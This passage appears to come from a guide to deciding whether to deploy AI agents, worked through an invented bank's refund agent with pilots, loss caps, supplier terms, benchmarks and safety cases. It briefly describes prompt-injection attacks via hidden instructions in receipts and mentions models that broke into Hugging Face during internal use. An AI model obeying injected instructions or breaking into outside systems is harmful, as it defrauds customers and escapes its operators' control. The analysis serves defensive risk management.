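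*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes "unknown knowns", risks that other fields have documented but AI testers overlook. The bank's fraud investigators may know that gangs try a few small claims before a large one, while the engineers testing the agent have never heard of this tactic. The engineers can close this gap simply by asking the investigators.

### Limiting the loss when its probability is unknown

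If a harm has probability p and would cost L, the expected loss is p × L, which can't be more than L. Suppose a bank's AI agent can pay refunds only from an account that holds $100,000. The bank can't lose more than $100,000 in refunds, even if fraud is certain, so it can bound its loss without knowing the chance of fraud.

A bound is useful only if it is low enough. The bank knows that the agent can't lose more than $200 million by paying an average refund on every request in a year, but that is far more than the bank would accept losing. To get a useful bound, the bank usually has to change the system, for example by keeping the agent's money in a separate account.

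The main weakness of this method is that it covers only the losses someone has thought to limit. The $100,000 account does not stop the agent from reading out a customer's balance to a stranger. Developers have a harder problem, because they can limit how many people use a model but not how much damage one user could do with a biological weapon.

### Comparing with similar technologies

A firm with no record of its own can use records from existing systems. European transport regulation uses a principle called GAMAB, after its French initials, which requires a new system to pose no more risk than the existing state of the art. Regulators can apply this to a new train because they have decades of accident records for old ones.

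Suppose that the bank introduced an online refund form some years ago and fraud losses tripled in the first year. In this example, most of the increase came after the fourth month, when a method of cheating the form spread among customers. The form and the agent both let people claim money without speaking to a member of staff, so the bank should expect some increase in fraud with the agent too, but not in the first few weeks.

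The form's record may be a poor guide to the agent's fraud risk because the form accepted only fixed answers, whereas customers can argue with the agent. Human staff are also a poor comparison, because a trick that fools one employee may not fool the next, but a trick that fools the agent may work in every conversation. *Dark Speculation* objects more broadly that established methods of estimating risk come from fields where people have observed the harmful events and can describe their frequency and severity. The bank could reasonably use the form's record as a minimum for its fraud estimate, but not as a maximum.

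### Imagining the failure and explaining it backwards

In a premortem, a team assumes that its project has already failed and explains why. In the procedure described in *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007), the leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Working alone, each person writes down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally keep quiet about. They then take turns reading out one reason each until the list is complete, and the project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

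In one session, a team was preparing to give advanced algorithms to military planners. A member who had said nothing in a long kickoff meeting pointed out that the software would take hours to run on some laptops in the field. The developers had already written a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it.

The bank's staff could imagine that it is a year after launch and the bank has shut the agent down after a scandal, and each write down what went wrong. One person might write that the agent told an abusive former partner where a customer had been shopping. Another might write that it refused refunds more often to people with poor English, and that nobody noticed because refusals don't show up as losses. The bank can turn the first story into a test of how the agent checks identity, and the second into a monthly comparison of refusal rates.

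The evidence for premortems is encouraging but limited. *The premortem*, a review of the research, explains that the original 1989 study found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it had already occurred, but did not assess the quality of those reasons. Klein reports the result as a 30% improvement in people's ability to identify correct reasons. In a later experiment with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, teams had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Teams using a premortem found more risks that expert judges rated both creative and plausible than teams using ordinary brainstorming. They were also better at finding the serious problems that people had missed in the real project on which the exercise was based.

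A premortem doesn't show how likely the failures a team imagines are, and a vivid one can get more attention than it deserves. A short list may only mean that the team lacked imagination. Even so, a premortem takes only an afternoon, and some developers have not committed to anything similar. Stelling and colleagues gave one company's framework 0% for finding unknown risks because it mentioned no internal or external procedure for looking for new kinds of risk before deployment.

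### Choosing a plan that does tolerably in many futures

Robust decision making is a method for choosing when people cannot agree on the probabilities. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes its aim as improving decisions rather than predictions. Analysts simulate each plan in many plausible futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and revise it. They look for a plan that performs acceptably in most of those futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

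The bank can do a small version of this by hand with three scenarios. In the first, the agent works as tested. In the second, a hidden flaw makes it wrongly pay 3% of requests. The bank would notice this during a pilot, but in a full launch it would notice only after six months. In the third, fraudsters wait for the full launch and then make 40,000 false claims that get past every safeguard.

The agent saves $3 million a year in staff time, or half that if it handles only refunds of up to $50. A pilot takes ten weeks and saves nothing, because staff check every decision. The table shows the first year's gain or loss, in millions of dollars, compared with leaving refunds to staff. The figures exclude the staff's own mistakes.

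| Plan | Works as tested | Hidden flaw | Patient fraudsters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch in full | +2.8 | −1.5 | −5.2 |
| Pilot, then launch in full | +2.3 | −0.1 | −5.7 |
| Pilot, then refunds up to $50 only | +1.2 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| Leave refunds to staff | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One rule, called max-min, is to choose the plan whose worst result is least bad. Here that means leaving refunds to staff, because every other plan loses money in at least one future. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate economics, describes this rule as often too conservative. A firm using it would reject the agent even if the worst possible loss were $1.

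The review also describes a rule based on regret, the gap between a plan's result and the best result any plan achieves in the same future. If the bank leaves refunds to staff and the agent would have worked, its regret is $2.8 million. The largest regret is $5.2 million for an immediate full launch, $5.7 million for a pilot followed by a full launch, and $1.6 million for the plan with the $50 limit. The bank would choose the plan with the limit because its largest regret is the smallest.

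The answer depends on which futures the bank includes. Without the patient fraudsters, a pilot followed by a full launch would have the smallest maximum regret, $0.5 million. Staff who favoured that plan could get it chosen by leaving the fraudsters out of the table, which also omits any future nobody has imagined. Ziosi and colleagues also note that the method is widely used for climate and disaster risks but largely untested for advanced AI. Developers would find the table harder to fill in, since they would have to compare lost lives with lost medical research.

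### Precaution and its costs

The precautionary principle favours safety under uncertainty, but its versions differ greatly in strength. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) quotes two of them. The Rio Declaration of 1992 holds that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Declaration of 1998 goes further and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

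Sunstein objects that the strong version "leads in no direction at all", because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. If the bank keeps the agent switched off, its staff will keep paying 800 refunds a year in error, and customers will keep waiting for money they need. A developer that withholds a model that can find software flaws leaves those flaws for attackers to discover. A rule that forbids any step that might cause harm would forbid both releasing the model and withholding it.

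Sunstein suggests that people overlook forgone savings because of loss aversion, the tendency to dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain. Newspapers would report a $3 million fraud, but a bank's failure to save $3 million a year is just as real a cost and will not appear in its accounts.

This is a strong argument against treating precaution as a complete rule, but some harms still deserve more caution than others. Sunstein (2006) defends two narrower principles in a later paper, *Irreversible and Catastrophic*. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. When the worst case is a catastrophe, they should take special precautions against it.

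The bank could buy such an option by keeping a third of its refund staff for a year after launch, at a cost of $1 million. If the agent proved harmful, the bank could switch it off and still pay refunds. But the narrower principle still requires judgement, because the bank would have to decide whether the option is worth $1 million without knowing how likely it is to need it.

### Who has to prove what

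Sometimes a firm can neither show that a model is dangerous nor rule it out, as was the case for OpenAI with Astra's hacking ability. Whether the firm may release the model then depends on who has the burden of proof. It must wait if it has to prove that the model is safe, but not if critics have to prove that the model is dangerous.

The main argument for placing the burden of proof on developers is that they have the information about their models. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) borrows this reasoning from Judge Weeramantry's 1995 dissent in New Zealand's case against France over nuclear tests. Weeramantry thought it logical to reverse the burden where damage might be irreversible, because the party causing the threat may hold most of the facts about it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds that developers learn about their models earlier than regulators do, and that some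 of this knowledge is hard to share even when the law requires it. At the bank, the project team knows the agent better than the risk committee does, so the team should have to make the case for launching it.

Nobody can prove that a model has no unknown risks. Ziosi and colleagues make this point about safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They warn that relying on safety cases may create a false sense of safety, especially about unpredictable failures with severe effects. A regulator that demanded complete proof would either block every model or favor the developer that wrote the most persuasive documents.

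*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* also describes a weaker reading of the precautionary principle, in which uncertainty justifies restrictions but doesn't require them. This reading lets a regulator act before it has proof of danger, but doesn't settle when the regulator should act.

A sensible compromise is to demand more proof for decisions that are harder to undo. For a small trial that the bank can stop at any time, the project team could be required to show only that the limits on the damage will hold. Before a step that can't be reversed, the team should also have to show that serious harm is unlikely, and the bank should wait if the team doesn't know.

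### Staged release

In a staged release, a firm gives access or permissions in steps, each depending on the results of the one before. The firm accepts some delay and a limited loss to get information that tests can't provide.

Economists disagree about how fast the steps should be. Gans (2025) argues in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* that if regulators learn about harms only from real use, faster adoption is generally better because problems come to light sooner. Economic Policy's summary, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, notes that the argument is weaker if nobody can reverse the rollout. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) find in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that gradual adoption is best for society when people learn about the risks over time. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because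 discovering a problem early is most valuable when a firm can still act on it.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh, 2026) models firms that learn both by using a technology more widely, which may do irreversible damage, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. Koh proves that a cap on how fast use can grow, adjusted over time, gives the best worst-case guarantee when a regulator doesn't know how firms learn. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) reaches a similar result for a limit on total use, and finds that the regulator should move the limit only when its own view of the technology's safety changes. For the bank, this would mean that the risk committee expands the agent's use because of evidence it has seen, not because the project team has become more confident. Both results come from mathematical models, and the bank can't use them to work out how large each step should be.

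In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, publishing four sizes over nine months (*The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, 2023). *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report, explains that the gaps allowed time for risk analysis and that findings from the smaller models informed decisions about the larger ones.

Releasing a model in stages protects people only if the firm can return to an earlier stage. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can then easily update or withdraw every copy. The developer can do neither once the weights are public. In 2022 Stability AI began with hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion, intending to release the weights later, but they leaked after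 12 days. A developer therefore has to protect the weights from the start, and should treat publishing them as a separate decision that needs much stronger evidence.

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about measures including staged release. Many thought staged release could reveal unforeseen risks early and give firms time to adapt. Others pointed out that some harms emerge only at a larger scale or with more varied users, that bad actors could wait for full deployment, and that a stage that missed a major risk would give false assurance. The experts gave opinions on how well the measure would work if the law required it and firms carried it out properly, and only 7.9% of them worked in industry.

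Developers often have their own staff use a model first. Ziosi and colleagues report that little is known about how companies decide to do this, although the most advanced systems are often in internal use before anyone outside has access. This stage can be dangerous even with few users, since the models that broke into Hugging Face in July were still in OpenAI's own research systems.

### The bank's pilot

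The bank decides to let the agent handle 10,000 real requests. Sending it every request would take four days, so the bank sends only one in twenty to extend the pilot to about ten weeks and allow time for complaints to arrive. The agent pays refunds from a separate account that holds $100,000, has no overdraft and gets no further money. This limits total refunds to $100,000 without relying on the payment log that both the staff and the spending cap use.

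The account can pay 500 refunds of $200 each, or one for every 20 requests. If the money runs out, staff issue the remaining refunds while the agent continues to record what it would have done. If every payment were wrong, the bank would lose $100,000, which is a fifth of its limit on expected loss and a fiftieth of the $5 million it treats as a disaster. If the agent makes errors at the 0.1% rate the bank allows, it will pay about 10 wrong refunds during the pilot, or $2,000.

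The pilot should reveal problems missing from the bank's old records, such as errors on a new type of account. At the rates assumed earlier, it would include about 200 requests from such accounts and 20 wrong payments on them, tripling the expected number of errors. Because staff check every decision, they would soon see what those 20 had in common.

It is much less informative about organised fraud. A group with a trick worth $8 million has little reason to use it on an account that holds $100,000. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 25% chance that such a group has a working trick, and that a group with one would use it during the pilot only one time in ten. A quiet pilot would lower the 25% only to

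(0.25 × 0.9) ÷ (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75) = 23%.

Ten weeks is also shorter than the four months cheating took to spread on the online form. A trick may spread only once many people use the agent. If one customer in 1,000 posts online about an excuse that worked, the pilot will produce 10 posts and a full year will produce 1,000.

The $100,000 limit on the refund pool doesn't cover leaked data or legal harm. If the agent can open the records of all two million customers, one successful attack during the pilot could expose all of them. The bank can reduce this to at most 10,000 people by giving the agent access only to the accounts of customers in the pilot. At an assumed cost of $150 a person for notices and compensation, a leak of all 10,000 records would still cost $1.5 million. A court or regulator could order the bank to pay more, and no payment would make the information private again. Before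 the pilot starts, the bank therefore needs legal advice and separate evidence about leaks, such as the results of test attacks on the agent while it has access only to made-up customer records.

Wrong refusals are easier to correct, because staff can find them and pay the customer within days. But a customer who missed a rent payment in the meantime may have suffered harm that the refund doesn't repair.

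The bank can't keep the same protection if it enlarges the pool as the service grows. At one refund for every 20 requests, a full year would need $10 million, twice the loss the bank regards as a disaster. Staff could instead refill a smaller account each week after checking the payments, but the limit would then depend on them noticing fraud, and the bank thinks there is a 40% chance that they would miss a large one. Once the pool has to exceed $5 million, at about 500,000 requests, the bank needs evidence that a disaster is unlikely as well as a limit on the loss.

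## When the model comes from a supplier

A supplier trained the model behind the bank's agent, and the bank can't inspect the weights or the training data. The supplier may also replace the model before the bank has finished testing it. But if the agent pays the wrong person, the bank loses the money and has to answer to its customers and supervisors, so it needs its own assessment, whatever the supplier decided about release.

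### What bank supervisors expect

Banks have more practice than most firms at assessing suppliers' models, because they have bought credit-scoring and fraud-detection models for decades. In 2011, US supervisors issued SR 11-7, guidance on the risks of relying on models. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it in April 2026 with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

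SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving", so it does not cover the bank's refund agent. It defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. That definition would include a statistical model that scores payments for fraud, but not the automatic check on transaction records if the check only applies fixed rules. One refund could pass through all three systems, so a bank that controlled only what SR 26-2 covers would overlook the agent that decides the payment.

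A footnote in SR 26-2 says that banks should still use their own risk management to choose controls for tools the guidance doesn't cover. The guidance is not enforceable, but regulators can act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

Several of its principles suit an AI agent well. One is "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to force changes. Another is that a bank should validate the products it buys, even if the vendor withholds the code, data or method, and should keep comparing their output with actual outcomes. A third is to consider weaknesses that several models share, which matters if the refund agent and five other tools all run on one supplier's model.

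The principle of conceptual soundness is harder to apply. It calls for a review of a model's design and assumptions, which a bank can't do for a language model it can only send requests to. The guidance says comparing a model with others is sometimes more practical, and a bank buying an AI agent will depend heavily on such comparisons.

The OCC, one of the other two regulators, announced in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would soon request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request gathers views but does not impose duties on banks.

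Singapore has gone further. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, the Monetary Authority of Singapore issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents. The tracker gives October 2027 as the date for the requirements on oversight and risk management systems, and October 2028 for those on life cycle controls and firms' capabilities. A bank should confirm these dates with the Authority before planning around them. Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* describes two handbooks from March 2026 that a bank can use to prepare now. One contains case studies from financial firms, and the other covers guardrails for generative AI in banking.

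The UK has relied more on general rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority's principles on model risk took effect in May 2024 for banks that use approved internal models to calculate their capital. The principles cover qualitative output as well as numbers, so they can apply to a language model's text. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers, said in 2025 that it planned no extra rules for AI.

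### Listing and ranking the uses

The bank first needs a list of everywhere it uses AI. The easiest uses to miss are features vendors have added to the bank's existing software and chatbots staff have started using on their own. For each use, the bank should record the supplier, the exact model version, the data the system can read, the actions it can take, who is responsible for it, and how the work would get done without it.

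The bank can then rank the uses by impact (how much harm a wrong output could do), complexity (how hard the system is to understand and test) and reliance (how much the bank acts on the output without checking it). The table ranks three of the invented bank's uses.

| Use | Impact | Complexity | Reliance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying refunds | Money goes to the wrong people | High: long conversations, uploaded documents, payment software | Nobody checks before payment | High |
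| Drafting replies to complaints | A customer gets wrong advice | Medium: free text, but no access to payments | Staff approve every reply | Medium |
| Searching the staff handbook | An employee applies the wrong rule | Low: finds a page and quotes it | Staff can open the page | Low |

If a firm scores each factor from 1 to 3 and adds up the scores, uses with very different impacts can get the same total. A simple tool that staff consult, along with other evidence, before closing a customer's account might score 3 for impact, 1 for complexity and 1 for reliance. A tool that writes and publishes social media posts might score 1, 2 and 2. Both total 5, but wrongly closing an account is much worse than publishing a dull post. The bank can avoid treating them alike by giving every use with the highest impact score a full assessment, whatever its other scores.

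Staff tend to rely on a tool more over time without anyone deciding that they should. If they now send 98% of the drafted replies unchanged, either the drafts are very good or the staff have stopped reading them. The bank can find out which by planting errors in some drafts, and should move the tool up the ranking if staff miss most of them.

SR 26-2 suggests that a bank may need only to identify models that matter little and watch for changes that would make them matter more. The handbook search, for example, could stay at the bottom of the list for years and then move up when someone connects it to the customer chat.

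### Reading the system card

Developers usually publish a system card with a major model, describing the tests they ran and the risks they found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers subjects including weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful content and how the model behaves as an agent. The last of these is closest to the bank's concerns. But Anthropic doesn't have the bank's refund rules, customer records or payment software, so it can't measure the model's error rate on the bank's refunds.

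Many of the results compare the new model with an older one. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the model reads. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every test of these attacks that Anthropic reports. This helps a bank choose between the two models, but it doesn't show that either is good enough. Suppose the attacks succeeded 4% of the time against the old model and 2% against the new one. A fraudster who sent the new model 100 receipts containing hidden instructions would still have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, if each attempt were independent. The bank could reasonably refuse to let the model pay refunds, even if Anthropic could reasonably release it because of the improvement.

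The bank also has to check which system each result applies to. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in its products, so the products may do better. To measure the model's skill at running influence campaigns, it used a version with reduced safety training that customers do not use. It has also temporarily set its cybersecurity safeguards to a wider margin while it works on reducing false alarms. If the bank's fraud team uses the model to study malicious software, the safeguards may block legitimate requests now and fewer of them in a few months, even if the model stays the same.

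Launch announcements are a poor substitute for the system card. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) highlights the best score of any model on the company's automated behaviour audit, while acknowledging that its alignment testing "still has limits". The system card includes less flattering results, such as Opus 5.5 having the lowest rate of refusing malicious requests among the models Anthropic tested as agents in coding and computer-use settings.

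The announcement also mentions testing by METR before release. METR (2026) studied whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, using five tasks and ten business days of access. It did not set out to verify that Anthropic had complied with any threshold, and it did not assess the model's alignment, so a bank cannot take the testing as independent confirmation that the model is safe.

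The bank should save a dated copy of every document it relies on. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI changed published figures for GPT-6 Astra after launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a change log, which makes later edits easier to spot.

### Asking for what is missing

After reading the card, the bank can send the supplier a short list of questions. It should decide in advance what it will do if the supplier doesn't answer.

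| Question | If the supplier won't answer |
|---|---|
| Which version, settings and safeguards did you use in the published tests? | Treat the scores as a rough guide and rerun the ones that matter |
| How many tests and failures are behind each rate? | Leave the rate out of the risk estimate |
| Can you change the model's behaviour without changing its name? | Assume so, and run a fixed set of test requests every day |
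| Do you keep our customers' data or train on it? | Send no real customer data |
| Which other companies handle our requests? | Assume that one failure could stop every use at once |

A large supplier may have little reason to answer a small bank's questions. The bank would have more influence if it asked together with other banks, or if it could credibly buy from someone else. If the supplier still doesn't answer, the bank should keep its cautious estimates, such as the 25% chance it gave that the agent is easy to fool.

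### Choosing a model by how often it guesses

A customer may ask the agent something that the bank's documents don't answer, such as whether a refund will affect a pending mortgage application. The agent should pass the question to staff instead of making up an answer. In a hypothetical case, this happens in 2% of requests, or 20,000 a year, and the bank will accept at most 3,000 made-up answers a year. Its threshold is then a guessing rate of 15% for these questions.

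Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of whether models recognise the gaps in their knowledge. Their company, Artificial Analysis, compares AI models and publishes the results. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* calls the measure a "hallucination rate" and defines it as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions left unanswered).

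The table combines figures from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The last column shows what would happen at the bank if the guessing rate were exactly the same there.

| Model and effort | Guessing rate | Correct answers | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Made-up answers a year at the bank |
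|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% | 65–79% | 12–20% | 11,800 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% | about 65% | about 17% | 10,000 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% | 58% | about 5% | 2,200 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% | 48% | about 2% | 800 |

Both Gemini models would be within the bank's 15% threshold, and the other two would be far above it. Chance is unlikely to explain such large gaps, because each rate is based on more than 600 questions. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest guessing rate of the four but is second on Artificial Analysis' general index, so a bank that chose by overall ability could easily have picked it. The guessing rate makes up only 5% of that index, which means the 55-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Argon changes the index score by less than three points.

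The guessing rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% rate applies only to the other 42%, and it got about 5% of all questions wrong. A model with a higher guessing rate than another can still make fewer errors. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% correctly, and its net score, which is correct answers minus wrong ones, is 67. It therefore gets about 12% of all questions wrong, which is a guessing rate of 57%. By the same arithmetic, Opus 5.5 gets about 17% of all questions wrong, although its guessing rate is only 50%. The measure also misses lucky guesses, which count as correct answers.

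The test differs from the bank's work in other ways. It has 3,000 questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis asks each question once and gives the models no tools. The bank's agent can look up a refund rule and has instructions about when to call staff. Either could lower its guessing rate considerably, but a customer who keeps pressing for an answer might raise it. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy when it revised the test in October, so the new rates aren't comparable with older ones.

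The rate also depends on a model's settings. Carbon's was 11% at high effort and 4% at medium effort, so the bank should compare models at the settings it plans to use. The table's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and Opus 5.5 are both for maximum effort, so they don't show how often those models guess at lower effort.

Argon's caution meant that it gave no full answer to about half of the questions, compared with about 17% for Opus 5.5. If the agent were equally cautious about questions that the bank's documents do answer, staff would have to deal with far more customers. The bank may also be unable to buy Carbon, which Google was offering only to selected users when it launched in October. The figures are a good reason to shortlist Carbon and Argon if they are available, but not to reject the other two models without trying them.

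### Running acceptance tests

In an acceptance test, the buyer checks a product against requirements it has set before agreeing to use it. The bank should give every shortlisted model the same refund requests, instructions and software, and apply the pass marks it has already chosen, including the limit of 0.1% wrong payments. Public benchmarks can help the bank draw up the shortlist. τ³-Banking, which Artificial Analysis runs, is closer to the bank's work than a knowledge test because agents have to search a large collection of documents and use software to resolve customers' banking problems.

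The bank can measure guessing directly by writing 500 realistic questions that its documents don't answer and giving them to the agent. If the agent makes up an answer to 55 of them, its guessing rate is 11% and the 95% upper bound is about 14%, just within the threshold. The bank should mix in questions that the documents do answer, or it might choose an agent that passes every question to staff.

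The bank can borrow a scoring rule from another of these benchmarks, AutomationBench-AA, which tests agents on business software. An agent gets no credit for a task if it breaks a rule, even if it completes everything else. The bank could likewise fail the agent on any test in which it reveals another customer's details, however well it handles the refund.

Under SR 26-2, banks should validate a model before using it, but in urgent cases they may start early with limits on use or closer monitoring. The bank's pilot, with its $100,000 account, is a good example of such limits. A bank should be wary of treating a supplier's discount deadline as an urgent need.

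### Terms on updates

The bank's test results apply only to the version it tested. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cost 20% less than GPT-6 Astra and scored five points higher on Artificial Analysis' index, but its guessing rate at maximum effort was 59%, up from 50%. Google's rate rose from 4% to 11% between Argon and Carbon, which would have put the model over a bank's 10% threshold. An update can also lower the rate. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) reports that an earlier Google update cut it from 88% to 50% on the old set of questions, with little change in accuracy.

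New versions arrive faster than a careful bank can test them. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) lists four Claude Opus releases between April and September 2026, spaced 42, 57 and 60 days apart. A bank that needs three weeks for acceptance tests, ten for a pilot and one for approval takes 98 days to adopt a version, so it could adopt only about every second release. If the supplier withdrew each version when the next came out, the bank would never finish testing one in time to use it.

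The contract should therefore let the bank stay on a named version for a fixed period, and require at least 98 days' notice before the supplier withdraws it. It should also cover changes that leave the name the same, such as new safeguards, different default settings or a switch to a cheaper model at busy times. Maier argues that a seller can adjust the quality of a hosted model through controls the buyer can't see. The argument doesn't show that any supplier has done this, but the bank's daily test requests would help to detect it.

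Staying on an old version is also risky, because a newer version may fix a weakness that fraudsters already know about. The contract can allow the supplier to make urgent security fixes at short notice. The bank would then reduce the agent's permissions, perhaps by having staff approve every refund, until it has rerun its main tests on the fixed version.

### Terms on incidents

The supplier may learn about a new trick from another customer long before criminals use it against the bank. In the bank's fraud scenario, criminals take $1 million a week. If the spending cap failed and the bank learned of the fraud only from the supplier, a warning after two days would limit the loss to about $300,000, but by 30 days the bank would have lost about $4.3 million.

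The contract should require the supplier to report incidents within a set number of hours, and should define an incident broadly enough to include attacks on other customers, data leaks and failures of the supplier's safeguards. Even if the supplier can't discuss other customers, it can usually describe how an attack worked without naming the victim, which is what the bank needs. The bank should also keep its own log of every request and payment, because it may have to investigate before the supplier is ready to help.

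Firms often give too much weight to compensation terms. If the supplier limits its liability to a year's fees of $300,000, an $8 million fraud would still cost the bank $7.7 million.

### Terms on exit

A supplier may withdraw a model, raise its prices or go out of business, or the bank may decide the model is too risky to keep. SR 26-2 gives no advice on contract terms for these cases, but the same regulators' 2023 guidance on third-party relationships covers contracts and termination. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to have exit plans for important outsourced services.

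The bank should make sure it owns its instructions, test requests and logs, and can take them to another supplier in a usable form. The contract should require the old supplier to keep the service running long enough for an orderly move, delete customers' data, and confirm the deletion in writing.

A written plan can still fail if the bank has too few staff to carry it out. The bank handles about 2,740 requests a day. If it has kept a third of its refund staff and they can deal with a third of the requests, switching the agent off would leave about 1,830 unanswered every day. After 30 days, nearly 55,000 customers would be waiting. If the bank had tested a second supplier's model and could switch to it in five days, the backlog would be about 9,000. The bank should rehearse the switch on a quiet day and check that the two suppliers don't depend on the same data centre.

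## Making, recording and revisiting the decision

The bank now has its thresholds, its test results and a draft contract with its supplier. Someone still has to decide whether to switch the agent on, and record the reasons so that colleagues can check later whether they still hold.

### Four possible decisions

A firm can release a model, restrict it, delay it or withdraw it.

| Decision | When it makes sense | What to record about it |
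|---|---|---|
| Release | The estimated risk, plus the allowance for uncertainty, is within the threshold | The exact version, uses and permissions the firm has approved |
| Restrict | The risk is acceptable only for some users or uses | Each limit, who enforces it, and what evidence would justify loosening it |
| Delay | The risk is too high or too uncertain, but more work could change that | What is missing, who will supply it, and which work continues meanwhile |
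| Withdraw | New evidence puts a model already in use above the threshold | What changed, who loses the service, and how they will manage without it |

Every record of a deployment decision should state the threshold as it stood before testing, the evidence for and against going ahead, and the margin between the estimated risk and the threshold. People who disagreed should write their own objections, since the project team may make them sound weaker than they are. The record should also list the conditions that would overturn the decision. "We will review this if circumstances change" is too vague, because staff can always say that circumstances haven't changed enough.

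### A safety case for the bank's agent

A safety case breaks one overall claim, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, into smaller and smaller claims until evidence supports each one.

Suppose the bank's pilot produced 8 wrong payments in 10,000 requests. The project team now proposes a limited service in which the agent pays refunds of up to $50 unaided, from an account that holds $2 million for the year. Half of the million requests would qualify. The overall claim is that this service meets both of the bank's thresholds, $500,000 a year for expected loss and a 1% chance of losing over $5 million. (The figures are still invented.)

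| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors cost at most $36,000 a year | The pilot's error rate has an upper bound of 0.14%, which means about 720 errors of up to $50 | Other customers differ from those in the pilot |
| Fraud takes at most $2 million, and the yearly chance of it is at most 10% | Testers could not make the agent overdraw the account. The bank estimates a 5% chance and doubles it | Someone tops up the account, or a trick spreads among criminals |
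| A data leak costs at most $2.1 million, and the yearly chance of it is at most 10% | The agent can open 2,000 customers' records a day, staff check the access log weekly, and a leak costs $150 a person | Staff skip the weekly check |

If all three claims are true, the expected loss is at most

$36,000 + (10% × $2 million) + (10% × $2.1 million) = $446,000 a year.

Even a year with both a fraud and a leak would cost about $4.1 million, less than $5 million. The bank would need a separate argument about refunds the agent wrongly refuses.

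This layout lets a critic attack a particular claim instead of the whole conclusion. It also shows how doubts add up. If the bank is 95% sure of each claim, and the claims are independent, it should be only 86% sure that all three are true.

The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them usually want to conclude that the model is safe to release. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) argues that a company can always write a case that convinces itself if the release matters enough to it. Anthropic's policy calls for developers to give a "strong argument" that risks are low, and Mowshowitz asks who decides whether an argument is strong. At present, the developer usually decides. Mowshowitz accepts that giving governments the final say would also be dangerous, since they could use a veto over releases as leverage. Mowshowitz concludes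 that nobody has yet found a process that people can trust.

A firm can reduce the problem by asking someone with no stake in the launch to write the strongest case against it. The bank asks one of its fraud investigators, who argues that the chance of a large fraud is closer to 20% than 10%. A 20% chance would raise the expected loss to $646,000, well over the limit.

### Who decides and who can object

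Anthropic has published one of the more detailed procedures for making these decisions. Every three to six months it issues a Risk Report on its models. Its experts draft the report, other staff look for weaknesses in it, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. For each threat, Anthropic has to assess the risk left after safeguards and discuss whether it has crossed the relevant threshold. It must also review some of its earlier decisions to use models internally, in light of what it has learned since.

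The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees how the policy is carried out, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do. Normally they only have to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors. But if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must approve the report. This extra check is sensible, because a company can use its rivals' recklessness to justify almost any release. Its weakness is that the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, so one of the two people who need the approval may also decide whether the role of marginal risk counts as "major".

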